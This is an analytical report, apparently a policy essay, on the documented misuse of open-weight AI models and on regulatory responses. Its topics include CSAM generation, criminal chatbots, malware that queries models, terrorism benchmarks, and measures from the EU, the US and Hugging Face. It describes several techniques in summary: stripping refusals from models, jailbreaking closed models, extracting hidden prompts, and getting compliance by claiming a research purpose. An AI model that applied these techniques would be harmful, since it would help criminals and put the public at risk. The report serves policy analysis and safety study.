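These growth rates are uncertain because the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports to them (the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). Another measure, the number of reports containing realistic AI imagery, rose 154%, from 193 to 491 (The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)). But the material undoubtedly exists, since analysts examined it themselves.

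The IWF's totals include images from every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how many came from open-weight models. Its evidence about open-weight models comes largely from watching offenders' forums. It calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them on their own computers without moderation. Some forums ban members who try to use closed services, because the provider might identify them.

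Analysts have also found the altered models. In December 2025, one dark-web forum offered 202 of them, including some that offenders had trained to imitate real children. The IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have used images of her abuse to train models that others can download for free.

The IWF points out that the jump in videos came in a year when many more open-source video models became available. This fits the idea that offenders quickly adopt released models, but it doesn't prove that those models produced most of the videos.

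### Language models sold for crime

Since at least 2023, criminals have been selling chatbots that they promise will never refuse a request. In July of that year, the security company SlashNext described one called WormGPT. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, but SlashNext had only his word for this. When SlashNext tried the chatbot, it wrote a persuasive email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice.

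Cato Networks, another security company, found better evidence in 2025 when it extracted the hidden instructions from two later chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. Its researchers concluded that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model from xAI. So a chatbot sold to criminals may be a closed model with a jailbreak added, which should not be counted as misuse of open weights.

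An advertisement is also weak evidence that anyone committed a crime. The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed was advertised for cyberattacks, but we can't tell from that whether anyone used it to attack a company. Casper found roughly 7,000 stripped models online, but their availability doesn't show that anyone misused them either. Many buyers of criminal chatbots may also be getting less than they paid for, since sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

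### Malware and break-ins

Malicious software can be easier to link to a model, because a program that relies on a model has to include it or connect to it. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, analysed a program called LameHug that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The program sent prompts to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service, then ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

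The program's code named an open-weight model, which is good evidence that the attackers used one. But the case is poor evidence that the model made them more capable, because it wrote simple commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, which a competent hacker could have written in advance. The attackers also used a hosted copy, so the host could have kept records and cut them off.

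A more elaborate program, CLOSEDQUORUM, became public in September 2026. It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue if one is unavailable (TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*). The developers of the first three publish open-weight models, but the program uses all four as online services. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes a free tool from Cisco's security researchers that helps defenders find such malware.

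One apparent case of criminal malware using a self-hosted model was a university experiment. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used gpt-oss. Researchers at New York University had written the ransomware and uploaded it to a site that checks files for malware.

Investigators who have only the traces of an attack on a victim's network may not be able to identify the AI model used. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. Some of the activity suggested a person at a keyboard, and some suggested an AI agent working in a loop. A pattern like this can reveal that an AI took part, but either an open or a closed model could produce it.

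Trends in attacks are even weaker evidence. *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (Uko, 2026) reports a 440% rise in attacks that hide malicious code on public blockchains, and links open-weight models to the increase. But attackers may adopt a technique for many reasons, and a rise in its use doesn't show which model, if any, helped with a particular attack.

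### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tracks public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools and linked them to more than 70 deaths (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The totals don't separate open models from closed ones or show how many of these people would have died if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

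The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Interviews like these are good evidence that a group uses AI, but weaker evidence of how much the AI helped.

Other cases are still allegations. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, begins with a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

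Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that many of the threats people expect are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. This is a useful warning against predicting what terrorists will do from what a model can do. But small models with their safeguards removed are also cheap and easy to get, so the same preference could lead terrorists to use them.

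### The counter-terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how models respond to requests terrorists might make. Researchers wrote the questions for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, launched in July 2026, so the results are not incidents of misuse. Nobody tried to carry out an attack with the answers.

The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were copies stripped of their safeguards. The researchers graded almost 2,500 answers, about 90 per model. They asked each question on its own, in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. To see how much the stated purpose mattered, they made the same requests with an openly harmful purpose, with a claimed research purpose, and with no stated purpose.

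The organisation judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a test that checked only the opening words would have counted these answers as safe.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the purpose was openly harmful and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. CAISI found a similar weakness when it tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on several other kinds of weapon.

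The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they account for only a small part of the overall result. Even if every answer they gave was usable, the other 25 models must have given usable help about 28% of the time.

Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate safer models from less safe ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The stripped copies and two Mistral models came last. The test included only four closed models, too few for a comparison of averages to mean much, but Falcon3's result shows that an open-weight model can refuse as well as a good closed one.

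That finding applies only to models as released. Anyone can strip Falcon3, and the 89% and 100% scores suggest what would follow.

The pilot also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation regards the results as a minimum because real users can rephrase a question and keep trying. But, as with TamperBench, an answer that graders consider useful may not work in practice.

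A larger round in October tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is strict, so if a test had 100 independent questions on such subjects, a model with a 1% chance of giving such an answer to each would have a 63% chance of failing. The failure rate can't be compared directly with the pilot's figure of one third because that figure counts answers, not models.

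Closed models also did badly in a US government test. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked for them.

### Why the record can't rank open and closed models

Most detailed public cases of AI misuse involve closed models. These cases alone aren't enough to conclude that criminals prefer closed models or that the danger from open weights is mostly theoretical.

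Anthropic runs its model itself, so it could publish a detailed account of the hackers and surveillance contractors it banned. Nobody can write such a report about misuse of a self-hosted model.

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 offences with closed models and 2,000 with self-hosted ones. If companies detect and publish 10% of the closed-model cases, and police identify the model in 1% of the self-hosted cases, the public record will contain 100 closed-model cases and 20 self-hosted ones. Closed models would appear to be misused five times as often, even though criminals used them half as often. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.

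Self-hosted use is sometimes discovered only because the user also used a closed model. Anthropic learned that Mali's phone-monitoring system ran on local models because the consultant who built it had used Claude for the design work. If he had used a local model for that too, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect.

Counts of closed cases have their own biases. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will appear to have more misuse than one that does neither. Cases also take time to reach the public, especially if they depend on a trial. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November 2026, so the lack of known attacks using it by early December is not reassuring.

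Even so, there may not be much hidden misuse. Some users went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude after Anthropic banned them, which suggests they thought it was better than the open models they could have run instead. If so, serious misuse of open models may really have been less common in 2025 and early 2026. Users will have less reason to prefer closed models as open ones catch up.

Misuse is easier to detect in some crimes than in others. An image of child abuse is evidence of a crime wherever it was made, and it can turn up on a forum years later. A fraudulent email is much weaker evidence that a particular model was misused, because a person or any of a hundred models could have written it. Fraud could therefore be the most common misuse of open language models and still barely appear in documented cases.

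Even for images, the IWF believes there are probably many more altered models than it can find. Offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange them through encrypted networks that its analysts can't monitor.

### What would leave a trace

The best evidence linking a self-hosted model to a crime would probably come from a seized device. Police might find the model's weights, saved conversations and drafts of a plan, which could show what the suspect asked and whether the answers affected the suspect's actions. But investigators first need a suspect and a device they can read. They also have to record which model they found, or crime statistics will list the case only as involving "AI".

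Malware can also reveal which model an attacker used. LameHug contained its model's name and the means of reaching it. Malware that contained the weights themselves would be even clearer evidence, but it would be conspicuously large, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about four gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine and sends only ordinary commands to the victim's machine leaves neither kind of evidence.

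Hosting companies may have logs of requests, and sites such as Hugging Face may be able to tell which accounts uploaded or downloaded a file. These records help most when investigators already have a name or an address to look for. Investigators can't use a download log alone to tell a criminal from the researchers and hobbyists who downloaded the same model, and the log doesn't include copies that people pass to each other.

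Image files sometimes contain information about the model and software that produced them, and altered models can contain the names of the images used to train them. The IWF has seen both, but offenders can remove this information.

### The first major attack

The Belfer Center's study of a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper, one of its four authors, explained the main ones to the Harvard Gazette (Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). The study defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI.

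Casper expects such an attack to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that AI companies and government testers already worry about most. He predicts the attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The prediction about models is less bold than it sounds, because it covers most of the models an attacker might choose. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against it, but many people would take a major attack as proof that the model's safeguards were poor. The prediction would be easier to test if it came with a list of the closed models considered well protected. It also gives no separate probability for open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether an attacker is more likely to use one of those or a poorly protected closed model.

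No mass-casualty attack has been publicly tied to an open-weight model, and Casper spoke of the first major attack as still to come. The deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's record are spread over more than 30 cases, and the organization didn't specify in its published summary which of the 11 tools the attackers used. Attackers may therefore have used an open-weight model in a smaller attack. If so, the public would probably learn of it only after police searched the attacker's computer and a court heard what they found.

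## What can be done when a release cannot be recalled?

Nobody can take back model weights once they are public. Developers and governments can intervene before publication, which can prevent the problem entirely, but only if every developer of a capable model takes part. After publication, websites and cloud companies can make a dangerous copy harder to find or run, and software makers, DNA suppliers and police can make it less useful to a criminal. These later measures still work after one developer has been careless.

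### Thresholds and tests before release

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a developer withholds a model's weights or attaches conditions to their release. Withholding the weights addresses one part of the asymmetry claim, that a single release can reach every malicious user at once. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose several tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Evaluators would ask whether a model is safe to publish under current conditions and, if not, which safeguards would make it so.

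A model that is good at finding software flaws might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, if programmers have fixed most of the flaws it can find. But waiting a year might achieve nothing if the danger is that a model could help someone make a pathogen with no vaccine.

Özcan and colleagues also suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. Researchers could then study a model closely without the developer releasing it to the public. But any recipient could leak the weights, so the arrangement would depend on every recipient keeping them secure.

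A threshold doesn't restrain companies that ignore it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, including its worst-case tests. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, criticises OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss because the company compared it with other available models and had no external oversight. It also notes that Meta published its most advanced models of the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

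Tests can also miss vulnerabilities, because even a worst-case test uses the attack methods available at the time, and the weights may circulate for years. Someone in 2028 can use newer methods to attack a model that passed its tests in 2026.

Staging a release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, gives testers and defenders more time, but the protection ends on the day of publication.

### The American voluntary review

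On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a kind of non-binding threshold for AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

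The classified tests behind the designation measure only hacking ability, so the review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking. Yet the claim that one user may be enough to cause serious harm is strongest in biology.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that government officials had begun deciding who received early access to closed models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

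Open-weight models have remained outside the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the detailed framework officials completed in August covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported on August 5, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. The government has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't check the details.

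The United States reviews models that a company could still withdraw and exempts those it couldn't, which is backwards for preventing misuse. The exemption has a practical reason, which is that a voluntary scheme has little influence over Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models. But it also covers American companies that might have cooperated.

In Anthropic's July 27 statement, Amodei instead proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He argues that testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

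A mandatory test would address the weakest-link problem better than a voluntary one because it would bind the least careful developer. Amodei acknowledges that it would have to apply worldwide, including in China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, since China would also suffer from an AI-assisted biological attack. But he also wants to deny China advanced chips, which may make its government less willing to cooperate.

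### The EU's rules for open-weight models

The European Union's AI Act already places binding extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability and could do harm on a large scale. Any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to qualify, and the European Commission can add others. A developer can argue that its model doesn't qualify, but must follow the rules until the Commission agrees.

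A model whose weights are published under a free licence gets some exemptions, unless it is a model with systemic risk. The table follows the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
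| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Required | Required |
| Notify the Commission | Not required | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

The rules apply to companies outside Europe if they make a model available there, including by offering it for download, so they cover a Chinese company that publishes a large enough model for anyone to download. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

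Someone who removes a model's safeguards usually takes on none of these duties. According to the Commission, a person who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 3 × 10^21 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a thousand times as much.

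The high limit exempts the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes. But it also means that the original developer has to anticipate, before publication, that others may strip the safeguards, because the Act puts no comparable duty on those who do. Developers can't easily monitor a released model, so the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning those who build on the model.

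The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its powers are meant to escalate, starting with requests for information and then evaluations of the model (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

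On September 11, a reporter asked the European Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order by switching the model off. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own files and stop offering the model as a service, but it couldn't delete anyone else's copy.

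An American bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran has the same limitation. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. No developer could publish such a model and comply if the requirement covered downloaded copies, but exempting them would leave out the copies that worry people most.

The EU also has few people to enforce its rules. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff, and that the Commission had struggled to get access to closed models such as Mythos. Open weights remove that obstacle because evaluators can download the model, but by then anyone who might misuse it can download it too.

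### What Hugging Face removes

Websites that host models can limit the damage from a release by making copies stripped of their safeguards harder to obtain. Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the policy covers the site's thousands of stripped models, since a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for crime.

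Stokel-Walker, writing in Transformer on November 11, found that Hugging Face enforced its policy unevenly. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed on the site, as did another stripped GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting some conditions. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 also remained available, although it was described as built for offensive cybersecurity and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one such model and left others.

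If a rule depends on how uploaders describe their models, they can easily evade it by changing the description and keeping the weights. Hugging Face could instead test how each model behaves, but even the unaltered Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A consistent rule against models that help with hacking might therefore remove the original along with the stripped copy, and defenders would lose the original too.

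*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that AI models are hard to moderate because they can contain objectionable content, as videos can, and are also open-ended tools. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules, but nobody can inspect everything a model might produce.

People who study or build stripped models disagree about what the site should do. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results to everyone is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular removal tool, said it only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, felt torn.

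Woodward's distinction matters most for people with little money or skill. If nobody could share a copy with the safeguards removed, each of them would need the money and expertise to remove the safeguards themselves. Moderation loses this benefit if another website or a file-sharing network offers a copy, so it is more likely to stop casual users than organised groups.

Removing models from hosting sites is still worthwhile for harms that add up across many offenders, such as sexual images made without consent. In July, a European watchdog found that seven of the nine leading image tools it examined on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Journalists had earlier reported that the site hosted thousands of models made to imitate real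 people without their consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week later. Many were clearly intended for sexual content, so uncertainty about their purpose can't explain the delay.

A new EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content applies from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The ban should be easier to enforce against a service that produces images than against a website that only stores model weights.

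### The dispute over Chinese models

Governments can also stop companies from hosting or using certain developers' models. American officials have considered several ways to do this with Chinese models, but by late November 2026 they had adopted none of those in the table.

| Measure | When officials considered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Official advisory discouraging use of the models | 2025 | Dropped |
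| Hosting only by companies that guarantee security and accept liability | 2025 | Dropped |
| Supply-chain rules against the models | 2025 | Dropped |
| Adding the developers to a trade blacklist, the Entity List | 2025 and 2026 | Dropped in 2025 and not imposed in 2026 |
| Sanctions | 2026 | Shelved |
| Ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers | 2026 | Shelved |
| Public disclosure by companies that use the models | November 2026 | Under consideration |

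Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials opposed to regulation stopped the 2025 proposals. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived them. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders don't see. It adds that if everyone relies on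 a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Nearly 200 startups also opposed broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He favours mandatory testing, strict controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

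The New York Times described Anthropic's role differently. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The two accounts may be compatible, since chip controls and action against distillation would also restrict those rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

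After the protests, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive. By October, it had still not used the trade blacklist against the Chinese developers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November, officials were considering making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026), but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

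A disclosure rule might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not hinder a criminal who runs a model at home with its safeguards removed. Most of the measures in the table would not either. A ban on dealings with cloud companies might have made it harder to rent hardware for the largest models, but only if it also covered customers who brought their own copy of the weights.

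Export controls can do less once a model's weights are published. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the controls. No such order could have made Kimi K3 unavailable worldwide after Moonshot published its weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

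The Chinese government could do much more than the US government to stop the release of a Chinese model. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models.

### Patches, DNA orders and prosecutions

After a release, defenders can still make the model less useful for misuse, for example by patching software so that it is harder to hack. Trump's June order created a clearinghouse, launched in July, where the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. The clearinghouse also covers open-source software, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

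Coordination can spare maintainers duplicate reports, but it doesn't give them more programmers, and Anthropic's backlog suggests that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. Another part of the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These organisations are often slow to install patches, so they may benefit more from practical help than from faster discovery of flaws.

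In biology, screening can target DNA synthesis, which a language model can't perform. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works equally well whether the customer got advice from a closed model, a model stripped of its safeguards or a textbook. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain.

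Screening can fail even if most suppliers do it well, because an attacker needs only one that misses the order. Suppose ten suppliers each catch a dangerous order 90% of the time, and the attacker tries them all. If they work independently, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting the order filled. If they warn each other, the first refusal can stop the later attempts, and the chance falls to about 10%. Screening also does little to stop people who already have samples, as the bird flu researcher who used Claude probably did.

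The last safeguard is prosecuting people who misuse a model. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecution punishes the crime and leaves researchers free to use the same model. It can reduce fraud and similar offences, where deterring even some offenders helps. But it will not deter someone willing to die in an attack, and convicting someone who started a pandemic would come far too late to prevent the harm. It is also difficult to prosecute criminals in countries that won't extradite them, and police need evidence, which a self-hosted model leaves little of.

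### Permanent releases and concentrated power

Opponents of restriction have a good argument that one country can't do much alone. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, despite years of American chip controls. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing capable models, many users would probably download Chinese ones. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once people on every continent are adapting and sharing models.

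Delay still helps, however, if defenders use the time. The argument is also much stronger against a national ban than against a rule that binds developers in both countries. Such a rule would need to cover relatively few companies, because training a leading model is expensive.

Concentration of power is a more fundamental objection. If only closed models are legal above some level of ability, a few companies and the governments that regulate them decide who may use the most capable AI. David Sacks describes the leading closed developers as a duopoly that wants the government to eliminate its open competitors. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department caused customers worldwide to lose two models at once. Nobody could have cut off a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines. Concentrated power may also be hard to undo, so restricting release could be an irreversible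 mistake too.

But publishing weights doesn't necessarily disperse power. Sharma argues that China gives models away to sell the technology around them and make other countries dependent on it. Nvidia, which profits when more people run their own models, is buying Hugging Face, where most of those people find them. Users of open weights still rely on the few companies that can afford to train the next model.

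The best argument for restriction is that a release is permanent and its harm falls on people who had no say in it. Özcan and colleagues write that, without better safeguards and standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". The developer gains users and prestige even if an attack harms people who may never have heard of the model.

The permanence of a release favours testing first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 100 but has a 5% chance of also causing harm worth 3,000. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 100 − 150 = −50, and never publishing has a value of zero. Now suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, raises no false alarms and causes a delay that loses 5 in value. If the developer withholds any model that fails, it publishes 96% of the time and the chance of harm falls to 1%.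 The expected value is then 96 − 30 − 5 = 61, which is better than publishing immediately or never publishing. However, if a rival would publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the test prevents much less harm.

Supporters of open weights also have a reason to accept testing, because one serious attack could turn the public against openness. Most of the major companies in the dispute reject a blanket ban, but they disagree about how much evidence of danger a government should need before it acts. The signatories of the July letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for fraud, because police can still protect other people after the first thousand victims reveal the problem. But the first demonstrated harm from a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophe.
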